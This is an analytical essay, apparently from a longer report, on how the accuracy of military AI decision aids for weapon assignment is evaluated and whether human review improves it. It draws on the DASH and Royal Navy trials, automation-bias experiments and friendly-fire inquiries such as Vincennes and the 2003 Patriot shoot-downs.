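### Who decided that a plan was viable

Breaking Defense reports only that the Air Force evaluated the plans. Henley does not say who the judges were, how many there were, what training they had or how they defined "viable and tactically valid". It is also unclear whether they knew which plans came from a machine. A judge who knows this may assess a tool's plans more leniently or more strictly. The Air Force ran the experiment, helped to design the framework for the tools and wants to buy such software, so an independent panel would make the result more convincing.

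Judges could guess a plan's source, because a machine's plan may be longer or tidier than one a crew wrote in a hurry. To prevent this, the organisers would have to put every plan into the same format and mix them up before the judges saw them. At least two judges should rate each plan separately, because experts can disagree, as the Patriot specialists did.

The comparison also depends on how "viable" was defined. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an operator in DASH 3, described some of the AI's outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a good foundation. A judge could count such a plan as viable because a crew could finish it, or as not viable because it couldn't be carried out as written. If the crews' plans were judged more strictly than the tools' plans, the tools would score higher even if the plans were equally good.

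Weather had caused trouble in DASH 2, but the DASH 3 simulation could not fully include it, and staff instead introduced events such as airfield closures and delays by hand. Ohlund told Henley that weather "wasn't a primary focus" of the experiment, although SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* calls weather data a key focus. If the judges had no information about cloud over the target, a plan with an infrared weapon could have passed in DASH 3 and failed in DASH 2. The rise from one tool's 70 per cent to another's 97 per cent therefore doesn't show that developers had fixed this kind of error.

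A viability score does not measure how good the viable plans are. With three interceptors and missiles A and B, all four ways of dividing the shots are viable, but the expected loss ranges from 2.1 to 10.108. A tool that always chose the worst division would still score 100 per cent. To rank the plans, the Air Force would have to run them in a simulator and report results such as targets destroyed, aircraft lost and weapons used. It has published no such results for DASH 3.

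The 48 per cent is also the share of plans that were viable, not the share of problems that crews solved. A commander needs only one workable plan for each problem. If a crew offers three plans, and each independently has a 48 per cent chance of being viable, the chance that at least one is viable is 86 per cent. The real chance could be much lower, because a crew that misunderstands a weapon may repeat the mistake in all three plans. The commander also has to recognise which plan is viable.

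The Air Force does not appear to have published a protocol or data set for any of these comparisons, so outside researchers can't check the scoring. They also can't test the winning tool, because the Air Force withheld the companies' names. The results are useful evidence that software can produce plausible plans very quickly, but much weaker evidence about how often those plans are right.

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing a plan that forces can execute.

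### Linking the tools together in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force held a larger sprint, called MASH, that joined three functions into one sequence. According to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, one tool recommended actions a crew could take against a target, another ranked the weapons or other capabilities for each action, and a third added the support needed to carry it out. In each simulation the three tools came from different companies, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed information between them.

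This is closer to how a crew would use the tools, but errors are more likely to accumulate. If each of three tools were right 90 per cent of the time and nobody corrected their mistakes, the whole sequence would be right only about 73 per cent of the time. A person checking each step could raise that figure but would slow the process somewhat.

Henley gives no accuracy figures for MASH. Captain Adam Sochia gave the most specific result, saying that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now complete five or six in that time. The team had also gained a week's practice, which may explain some of the improvement. An Air Force Research Laboratory scientist likewise reported more and better plans in the second week, after programmers had acted on the operators' feedback. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes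 Ohlund as saying that data analysis was continuing, but that early trends again showed much faster decisions.

The Air Force ran another DASH sprint in July 2026, according to a photo caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). Henley writes in the article that government software assessed runs with and without the companies' tools as they happened. Automatic scoring could make the comparison more consistent than human judgement. However, the laboratory describes the output as "process execution metrics", which could mean how quickly a crew finished each step and not whether its plan would have worked. The article contains no results from the sprint.

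Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Judges will find it harder to label plans for such problems valid or invalid, so the Air Force will have a greater need for simulated outcomes and a published scoring method.

### The Royal Navy's trial with live missiles

The Royal Navy has tested software for the assignment problem itself, in missile defence at sea. During Formidable Shield, a NATO exercise off Scotland in May and June 2021, the destroyer HMS Dragon and the frigate HMS Lancaster tried two AI applications against live supersonic missiles. Startle gave sailors alerts and recommendations as they monitored the aircraft and missiles around the ship. Sycoiea evaluated the threats and recommended how to deal with them.

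Scott (2021), in *RN evaluates AI decision aids as part of 'ASD/FS-21'*, says that Sycoiea automates threat evaluation and weapon assignment for a single ship or a whole force. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory led the work. The companies Roke and CGI supplied the applications, and BAE Systems helped connect them to the ships' existing combat systems. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time* says the software helps a commander select "the optimum weapon or measure", which suggests it can recommend soft-kill defences as well as interceptors.

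The Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021) makes the strongest claim, that Sycoiea lets a team identify missiles and choose the best weapon "more quickly than even the most experienced operator". The Navy gives no times for the software or the operator and does not describe a contest between them. A leading seaman on HMS Lancaster said that he had identified missile threats faster than usual and had even outwitted the operations room. His account is a good sign that sailors could use the software, but he was only one user, and he was describing threat identification, not weapon choice.

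Neither the Navy nor the government reports how often the recommendations were correct, whether experienced officers agreed with them, or whether a ship fired a weapon because of one. Scott writes that the exercise gave the laboratory a chance to evaluate the software's performance and gather live data to improve it. Any evaluation that followed may be classified.

Live firings include conditions that a simulator may get wrong, such as noisy radar tracks and delays between computers. They are expensive, so a trial can include only a few. If a ship stopped all five targets in such a trial, its true success rate could still be as low as about 55 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A navy would need many more engagements to show that its software assigns weapons better than its officers do. It could record the radar data from the live firings, then replay them in a simulator to the officers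 and the software separately, with the same weapons available to both.

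## Experiments on operators who receive machine advice

The tools in the DASH sprints and the Royal Navy's trial are decision aids, so the result depends on how well an officer uses the advice. An officer can lose the benefit of a good tool by overruling it at the wrong moments, or make a poor tool useful by catching its mistakes. Testing crews and tools separately can't measure either effect.

An experiment on machine advice needs three scores from the same problems: the person alone, the machine alone, and the person reviewing the machine's plans. Review is clearly worthwhile if the third score is higher than the other two. If it is higher only than the person's own score, the tool helps the person, but the machine would do better alone.

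### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence shows it is wrong. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two forms. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, and an error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. In the convoy example, the computer assigned only one interceptor to missile B. An officer who knew that B was heading for the troopship but approved the plan would make an error of commission. An officer who ignored a fourth missile visible on the radar display because the software had left it off its list would make an error of omission.

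The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine is more reliable. A measure that reduces one fault can increase the other. If a commander warns officers not to trust the software, they may reject more of its bad plans but also more of its good ones. An experiment therefore has to include both good and bad advice and report how people respond to each.

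Better software does not necessarily reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people made more errors from automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This may be because someone who has approved 200 good plans in a row has little reason to check the next one closely. Training may not be enough either. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, treats users' misunderstanding of a system's limits as a major cause of harm. But its case study of Airbus and Boeing aircraft concludes that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

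### Displays for officers in the combat information centre

After the Vincennes accident, the US Navy studied decision aids for air-defence crews in a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a prototype aid for the captain and the tactical action officer.

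The team first studied how experienced officers make decisions, then designed displays to support two kinds of reasoning. In recognition-primed reasoning, an officer matches the situation to a familiar pattern and takes the action that usually suits it. In explanation-based reasoning, the officer looks for an account that fits all the evidence, such as an off-course airliner with a faulty radio. Baseline tests in crowded coastal scenarios, where hostile aircraft are hard to tell from harmless ones, indicated that existing systems served experienced officers poorly.

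Navy researchers later reported that the prototype improved performance under stress. This is encouraging because the aid was built for the people who make these decisions at sea, and the scenarios resembled situations in which they make mistakes. But the prototype was a set of displays to help officers understand a situation and compare responses. It did not produce a complete assignment for them to approve or reject, so there was no score for the machine alone. The research supports giving officers better-organised information, but does not show how well they would review an algorithm's plan.

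### Planning missile strikes with an automatic option

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues tested a task much closer to weapon assignment, in which participants matched Tomahawk cruise missiles to a list of missions. Each missile had to have the right navigation equipment and warhead for its mission, and there were more missions than missiles. Participants could make the matches by hand or ask the computer for a plan. The computer's plan always obeyed the fixed rules but was usually not the best one available.

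Each participant played two scenarios. In one, they had five minutes and the priorities stayed the same. In the other, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, so that the least important missions became the most important. Participants then had 90 seconds to plan again. About half played this harder scenario first, to allow for the effect of practice.

Time pressure doubled the odds of participants asking the computer for help (95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio, 1.16 to 3.42). Their scores did not differ significantly between the two scenarios. Boussemart and colleagues suggest that the pressure may have been too mild to affect performance, or that the extra use of automation made up for it. A group without the automatic option would have helped separate these explanations. The team analysed data from only 16 people, mostly students, so the experiment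 could also have missed a sizeable difference.

The participants' accounts are anecdotal but useful. Some refused to use the computer's plan because the instructions said it was probably not the best. Several said afterwards that they should have used it when the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think of it. The best score in the harder scenario came from someone who accepted the computer's plan as good enough and then changed the assignment of one pair of missiles. This suggests a sensible division of work, in which the machine quickly produces a valid plan and the person improves one part of it. The team did not report how the unchanged plan would have scored, so it is unclear how much people generally added to it.

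### Identifying aircraft with an unreliable adviser

Much larger experiments have studied identification instead of assignment. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an online task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they each played ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

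In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could then change their answer. They read either that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained for the task or that its testing and training were still in progress. Horowitz and Kahn also randomised whether the recommendation was correct. On average, one round in nine was a control with no recommendation.

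Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This understates the influence of the advice, because participants had a reason to change only when it differed from their initial answer. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect recommendations assigned at random, the advice would differ in about half the rounds, whatever the participant's skill. If participants changed their answers only in those rounds, they followed the advice in nearly half of them.

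Horowitz and Kahn found that reliance on the AI adviser rose and then fell with a participant's background in AI, a measure that combines knowledge, familiarity and experience. Their model predicts that people with the least background change their answers 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent at intermediate levels and 16 per cent at the highest. This fits their theory that people who know a little about AI trust it too much. However, only 25 participants answered both of the AI knowledge questions correctly, so evidence about the most knowledgeable people is limited.

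Changing an answer is also the right choice when the advice is correct, so it does not by itself show automation bias. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, or 53 per cent, on a task where guessing would give 50 per cent. Someone who barely does better than guessing has good reason to follow an adviser that has supposedly been tested extensively. An experienced radar operator has less reason to do so. Even in this experiment, people with perfect practice scores changed their answers 18 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got every practice round wrong.

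Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it in 8.3 per cent of rounds and the civilians in 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores.

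This is good evidence that automation bias differs between groups, but weaker evidence that military training reduces it. The cadets got 77 per cent correct in the practice rounds, against 52 per cent for the civilians, and they knew more about AI. The adjustment should remove some of the effect of these differences, but probably not all, because five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. Another difference is that the civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

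Kahn and colleagues also report almost the same rate of algorithm aversion in the two groups, 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians. These figures probably don't measure how often people refused correct advice. The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, and the AI should have advised them in four-ninths of those, or about 524 rounds. The percentages use a total of 516, close to that number, so they appear to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was already right and kept the answer after receiving correct advice would then count as averse to the algorithm. The true rate could be much lower, and it could differ between the groups.

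Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, while this made almost no difference to the civilians. Officers who respond to information about reliability can adjust how closely they check a decision aid, if the information is accurate. In this experiment the description was not much help, because the adviser was wrong about half the time regardless of how it was described.

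### People and AI together across many tasks

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The difference in standard deviations, measured by Hedges' g, was −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

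The average combines two opposite effects. Adding the AI improved people's results when they were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better. If the Air Force's figures from DASH 3 are right, that task belongs to the second group.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated analysis that adds new studies as they appear, found a similar result in 420 papers. Combinations of people and machines scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than the better of the two. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average combination does better than about 70 per cent of people working alone, but worse than about 64 per cent of the results from the better partner. A company that reports only the first comparison can truthfully say that its tool improves human performance, although the tool might do better alone.

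These averages may not hold for missile defence, because most of the experiments concern other work and the effect of review varies a great deal between tasks. Comparing the combination with the better partner can also slightly understate the combination's benefit, because the better partner may have scored higher partly by luck, as with the best DASH tool. This bias is small when one partner is far ahead, but may matter when the two are close.

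### Fifteen nurses and 256 recommendations

In the hospital test in Gombolay and colleagues' 2018 paper, the team deliberately gave people both good and bad advice and counted how often they accepted each. None of the missile-defence experiments described so far did this.

The task was to run a labour ward, where a "resource nurse" assigns each patient a bed and a nurse. The team built a detailed simulation with a Boston hospital and recorded more than 3,000 decisions by seven experienced resource nurses. They trained a program on these decisions by the same method as for the decoy game. Fifteen other nurses then played the simulation with the program's advice. Each time a patient arrived, the program recommended a ward, a bed and a nurse, and the player accepted the recommendation or made a different choice.

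Each nurse played twice. In one session the program recommended its highest-ranked option, and in the other it recommended a poor one. Some of the poor options were impossible, such as an occupied bed. Others were possible but unwise, such as giving a new patient to the busier of two nurses. The nurses accepted 114 of 129 good recommendations (88.4 per cent) and rejected 112 of 127 bad ones (88.2 per cent).

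These rates probably overstate how well the nurses would detect bad advice on a real ward. All the bad advice came in one session, which averaged eight or nine recommendations, and a nurse who noticed two bad ones could reasonably suspect the rest. In real use, a bad recommendation would come without warning among many good ones. The published figure also combines the impossible options with the unwise ones, which must have been harder to detect.

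The rate for good advice may be misleading in the other direction. The team did not know when they built the program that one room contained cardiac monitoring equipment, so the program sometimes recommended a less suitable room for a patient with heart trouble. A nurse who rejected that recommendation was right, but the count includes this as a rejection of good advice. Such knowledge makes a human reviewer useful. An officer might likewise know that a launcher the software lists as ready has been unreliable all week.

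Gombolay and colleagues were testing whether the program had learned to tell good decisions from bad, and they used the nurses as judges. The same numbers measure the nurses' skill only if the program's labels were correct. The team did not measure how well the nurses would have done without advice, or what happened to the simulated patients. The test therefore provides only two of the quantities needed to judge whether review is worthwhile.

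### When review improves on the machine

A short calculation shows how these quantities fit together. Let m be the probability that the machine's plan is right. The reviewer accepts a right plan with probability a and rejects a wrong one with probability r. After rejecting a plan, the reviewer decides alone and is right with probability h. The final decision is then right with probability:

ma + h[m(1 − a) + (1 − m)r]

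The first term covers the right plans that the reviewer accepts. The expression in square brackets is the share of all plans that the reviewer rejects, some of them right and some wrong. Review beats the machine alone if the total is greater than m, which is true when:

h > m(1 − a) / [m(1 − a) + (1 − m)r]

The right-hand side is the share of rejected plans that were correct. Review therefore helps only if the reviewer's own decisions are correct more often than the plans they replace.

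The nurses' rates can illustrate this, although nobody knows whether air-defence officers would have similar ones. If the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, then out of 1,000 plans the reviewer rejects about 105 of the 900 right ones and 88 of the 100 wrong ones. Of these 193 rejected plans, 54 per cent were right, so the review improves on the machine's plans only if the reviewer, deciding alone, is right more than 54 per cent of the time. If the machine is right 97 per cent of the time, the reviewer rejects about 113 right plans and 26 wrong ones, and the threshold rises to 81 per cent.

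The last column of the table shows the result for a reviewer who is right 70 per cent of the time when working alone. All the figures are illustrative.

| Machine alone is right | Reviewer alone must be right more than | Right after review, if the reviewer alone is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | 86% |
| 90% | 54% | 93% |
| 97% | 81% | 95% |
| 99% | 93% | 96% |

In the first two rows, the person and the machine together do better than either alone, but in the last two, the same person makes the result worse. This matches the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found, although their experiments also include cases where a person who is better than the machine still benefits from its advice. In this model, a reviewer would have to be right more than about 98.5 per cent of the time to do better by ignoring a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time.

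If the crew accepted and rejected the machine's plans at the same rates as the nurses, the DASH 3 figures of 97 per cent for the machine and 48 per cent for the crew would make the final decision right about 92 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 plans, the crew would correct about 13 errors and introduce about 59. This is not a forecast, because the DASH figures have serious weaknesses, but it does show that having a person approve each plan doesn't automatically improve the results.

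### How the threshold changes with the reviewer and the task

The nurses' acceptance rate comes from only 129 recommendations, so chance in that rate alone could put the 81 per cent threshold anywhere from about 73 to 87 per cent. A larger problem is that the rates would probably change with the quality of the machine, since someone who works with a very accurate tool is likely to accept more of its plans, good and bad. If a reviewer accepts 99 per cent of right plans and rejects only half of the wrong ones, and the machine is right 97 per cent of the time, the threshold falls from 81 to 39 per cent. This reviewer shows more automation bias than the nurses did but does less damage on average, because the machine produces so few wrong plans.

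The calculation also assumes that the reviewer's own choice after rejecting a plan is equally accurate whether the rejected plan was right or wrong. But the machine's mistakes may occur in the hardest situations, where the reviewer is also more likely to be wrong. Review would then help less than the formula predicts. It would help more if the machine's mistakes were easy for a person to correct, such as choosing an infrared weapon on a cloudy day.

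The effect of review also depends on the number of possible answers. There may be several good ways to assign interceptors, so an officer who rejects one can still find another. A friend-or-foe decision has only two answers, so rejecting the machine's answer either corrects a mistake or creates one. Review then helps only if the person rejects more wrong answers than right ones. With the nurses' rates, this happens only when the machine is right less than about 88 per cent of the time. The same person reviewing equally accurate software could therefore improve weapon assignment but make identification worse.

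The formula also leaves out the time a review takes. In the earlier example with missiles A and B, a review that left no time for a second round of firing would raise the expected loss by 39 per cent, from 1.512 to 2.1. The reviewer would have to improve the plan substantially just to make up for the delay. If the computer finishes well before the moment to fire, the review does not delay firing.

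### When the errors are rare and grave

So far the calculation has counted every error equally. A commander may accept a few more ordinary errors, such as firing two interceptors where one would have been enough, to guard against a disaster. Review could then be justified even where it lowers the average number of right decisions.

Suppose again that the machine makes 30 errors in 1,000 decisions, one of them grave, such as leaving a crowded troopship undefended. A reviewer with the nurses' rates, who is right 48 per cent of the time when working alone, raises the total number of errors by about 46 but has an 88 per cent chance of stopping the grave one. If the reviewer never causes a grave error, review is worthwhile when one grave error does more harm than about 53 ordinary ones, as the loss of a troopship easily could.

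Whether review is worthwhile also depends on what the reviewer looks for. An officer could leave the details of the plan to the machine and check only for grave errors. Suppose this officer rejects 1 per cent of correct plans, lets ordinary errors through, and has an 88 per cent chance of stopping a grave one. Review is then worthwhile if a grave error does more than about six times as much harm as an ordinary one. A short checklist might focus officers on grave errors more reliably than a general instruction to review the plan, but that would need testing.

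This argument's weak point is its assumption that reviewers cause no grave errors. A tired officer who overrules a sound plan may also leave the troopship undefended. In the example, the reviewer with the nurses' rates makes about 139 decisions alone for every 1,000 plans. If more than about one in 160 of those decisions contained a grave error, review would increase the number of disasters.

To show that review is worth its average cost, an experiment would have to measure four things:

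- how often reviewers stop a grave error by the machine;
- how often they introduce one themselves;
- how much expected loss they add when they replace a good plan with a worse one;
- how long the review takes, and whether the delay costs the defence a chance to fire.

An experiment would have to use the same set of simulated attacks in four conditions: trained crews with the software, crews without it, crews who only review its plans, and the software alone. Each crew would need attacks that were new to it in each condition, and the order of conditions would have to vary between crews so that practice did not favour one condition.

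The hardest part is keeping the grave errors rare. If one plan in ten contained one, the crews would quickly learn to expect them and the experiment would overestimate how many they would catch in service, but at one in 1,000 most crews would never see one. A practical compromise would be to plant a single grave error late in a long session and use each crew only once for this measurement. The organisers would need about 40 crews to estimate the detection rate to within ten percentage points if it is near the nurses' 88 per cent, and almost 100 if it is closer to half.

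The second measurement would also require many decisions. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 160 of the reviewers' own decisions contains a grave error, the organisers would need about 470 of those decisions with no grave errors. At the nurses' rates and with a machine that is right 97 per cent of the time, crews would have to review about 3,400 plans, or 85 for each of 40 crews. They would have to review more if some crews were much more error-prone than others, because decisions by the same crew are not independent.

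## What the record of deployed air and missile defences shows

Official inquiries have examined several cases in which air defences shot down friendly or civilian aircraft. They describe what the machine showed, what the crew knew, how long the crew had and which decision failed. After a real engagement, investigators have to work out which recommendations were wrong from recordings, wreckage and people's memories, whereas the organisers of an experiment already know because they planted the errors.

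### Iran Air 655 and the altitude that nobody checked

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed about 290 people. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, reported in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team could compare the crew's testimony with second-by-second recordings from Aegis, the ship's radar and combat system.

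The recordings show that Aegis had accurate data. The airliner climbed steadily and stayed inside its 20-mile-wide airway. Its transponder answered the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) signals in Mode III, which civilian aircraft use. Aegis recorded no reply in Mode II, which only military aircraft use. However, Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft, and an operator had entered the contact as "unknown, assumed enemy".

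Within minutes of the airliner's take-off, the identification supervisor reported a Mode II code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had read it on a separate indicator that received replies from a set distance and did not follow the aircraft automatically. He left the indicator set on the airfield for almost 90 seconds, and it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. Another operator then labelled the airliner as an F-14 on the large screens in front of the captain.

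When the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending, although it was near 12,000 feet and still climbing. The large screens could not show altitude. The captain's adviser on air threats had the correct figure on his console but did not look at it, because he trusted the people making the reports.

Captain Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He was also directing a gun battle with Iranian boats, and one of his ship's two guns had jammed. He had planned to fire at 20 miles but waited until the airliner was about 10 miles away. The crew had sent repeated warnings and received no answer. The silence was weak evidence of hostility, since the inquiry found that the crew had not made clear which aircraft they were warning and that the airliner's pilots were probably too busy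 to monitor the civilian distress frequency.

The failure was in identification, but senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data. General Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the errors were not critical, because the contact would still have been "assumed hostile" without the F-14 label, and an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked from nine miles away. But Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent, so a correct report would have given the captain a reason to hesitate.

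The frigate USS Sides tracked the same airliner. The frigate's captain judged the aircraft harmless to his ship, and two of his crew recalled identifying it as a flight carrying pilgrims. This is the closest the case comes to a comparison between decision-makers, but the comparison is unequal because Sides was about 18 miles from the gun battle and the airliner was not flying towards it.

The Vincennes crew believed each other over the machine's data, which is the opposite of automation bias. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in how armed forces acquire and develop software contributed to the accident. Aegis worked as its designers intended, but the missing altitude display made the most useful number, altitude, easy to miss. That and the separate indicator support the argument, and Fogarty recommended that the Navy look at changing both.

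The case also shows how unreliable testimony can be. Several of the crew remembered the aircraft at about 7,800 feet before or at impact, but the recordings show that it passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell. Without the recordings, the investigators would have had several witnesses agreeing, wrongly, that the aircraft was descending before it was hit.

### A Tornado that fitted the profile of a missile

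On 22 March 2003 a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both airmen. The Patriot system had misidentified the aircraft, and the battery's crew accepted the identification. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming directly towards them. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal and received no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and their rules allowed them to do so in self-defence.

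The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile based on its flight path and lack of an IFF reply. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the RAF's board of inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria are less likely to miss a real missile, but if the enemy has few such missiles and many friendly aircraft are flying, most of the tracks that fit will be false alarms.

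Several safeguards failed. The Tornado's IFF system had probably lost power without warning its crew. The battery could send encrypted IFF signals but had not loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could contact its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board thought that the battery's crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly with that picture.

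A British ministerial report quoted by The Register (2004) referred to "inexperienced US troops". The board's own summary describes the crew as fully trained, but to recognise generic threats, not to spot false alarms. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

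Fast assignment software could give crews more time to identify targets, a benefit that speed comparisons don't measure. If the software can choose an interceptor in one second instead of 20, the crew can spend the other 19 checking what the target is.

### An order that launched an interceptor

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before any Patriot fired. They left batteries in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, but put the launchers on standby so that they could not fire until someone made them ready. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes this arrangement in *Patriot Wars*.

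On 2 April 2003, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He wanted them to prepare, but the first available launcher fired automatically. According to Hawley, the interceptor's seeker searched for the missile near the end of its flight and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to his aircraft carrier, died instantly.

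The standby rule had put a person between the computer's decision and the launch. It failed because the tactical director did not know, or did not remember under pressure, that the batteries were in automatic mode. An Army board later recommended a reprimand because he had not stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and that the board was judging with hindsight.

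This was a failure of tracking and coordination more than of identification in the narrow sense. If Hawley's account is correct, the crew fired at a false track and may not have known the F/A-18 was there, so a working transponder on the aircraft might have made no difference. The crew needed a way to recognise the false track and a command that could not be mistaken for an order to fire.

### Two wrong shots in 41,000 flights

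Patriot performed well against real missiles in the same war. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that crews had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot shot down two of these aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties. Those two shoot-downs made up 18 per cent of Patriot's 11 engagements. A very low error rate per flight can therefore produce a high share of wrong engagements when friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy missiles.

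The balance would be different in a heavy missile attack. With 100 enemy missiles, 1,000 friendly flights and the same error rate, Patriot would be expected to shoot down only about 0.05 friendly aircraft. The true rate would depend on how many batteries detected each flight and how they were operated, but the calculation shows why a mode that suits one war may not suit another. The Defense Science Board considered largely automatic operation necessary against heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to Iraq in 2003.

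The panel also found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Patriot, Aegis ships and radar aircraft did not share their tracks reliably, so a battery could be "very much alone". The panel recommended giving operators more control. However, Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) cites an Army briefing that said control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had deteriorated.

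Hawley doubts that adding supervision is enough. He argues that people are poor at monitoring a system that is nearly always right, and that a poorly trained crew makes a supervised system automatic in practice. He warned the Army about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. After 2003 the Army taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. His account is personal and gives no error rates, but it draws on more than 35 years of work with such systems.

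He still considers automation clearly necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive at once. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force went to the other extreme and barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to wait for permission. No more of them came during the campaign, so it never became clear how much harm the restriction could do.

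### The USS Gettysburg in 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea. One destroyed a jet, whose two crew ejected and survived. The other narrowly missed a second jet and fell into the water. According to The Washington Times (2025), the ship had mistaken the first jet for an incoming missile as aircraft returned from a strike on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen.

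The Gettysburg's crew had reason to expect an attack. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the strike group had entered the Red Sea seven days before the shootdown and had launched its first attack on Yemen a few hours before it. The Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crew expected. On the Vincennes, too, a battle already under way had made it more plausible that an approaching aircraft was hostile.

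The ship belonged to the same strike group as the aircraft it fired at, so other people in the group had information that could have prevented the shots. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for possible friendly fire, but commanders saw the danger too late to use it.

The 152-page investigation blamed a quick series of missteps and a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The U.S. Navy's summary, reprinted by Seawaves, lists a lack of integrated training among the causes. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that officials considered the loss preventable even though operations were intense.

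### Do the disasters come from assignment?

In all four cases, the defence fired when it should have held fire, so better assignment would not have prevented any of the losses. On the Gettysburg, a more accurate second shot would have destroyed another aircraft.

This pattern partly results from choosing cases in which defences shot down aircraft that were not enemies. Defences can also fail by not stopping a real attack. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the ship did not fire back. The US Navy then reminded its commanders that they did not have to wait for an attacker to fire first. Fogarty listed the Stark attack among the influences on the Vincennes captain 14 months later, so the effort to prevent missed attacks may have made mistaken shootdowns more likely.

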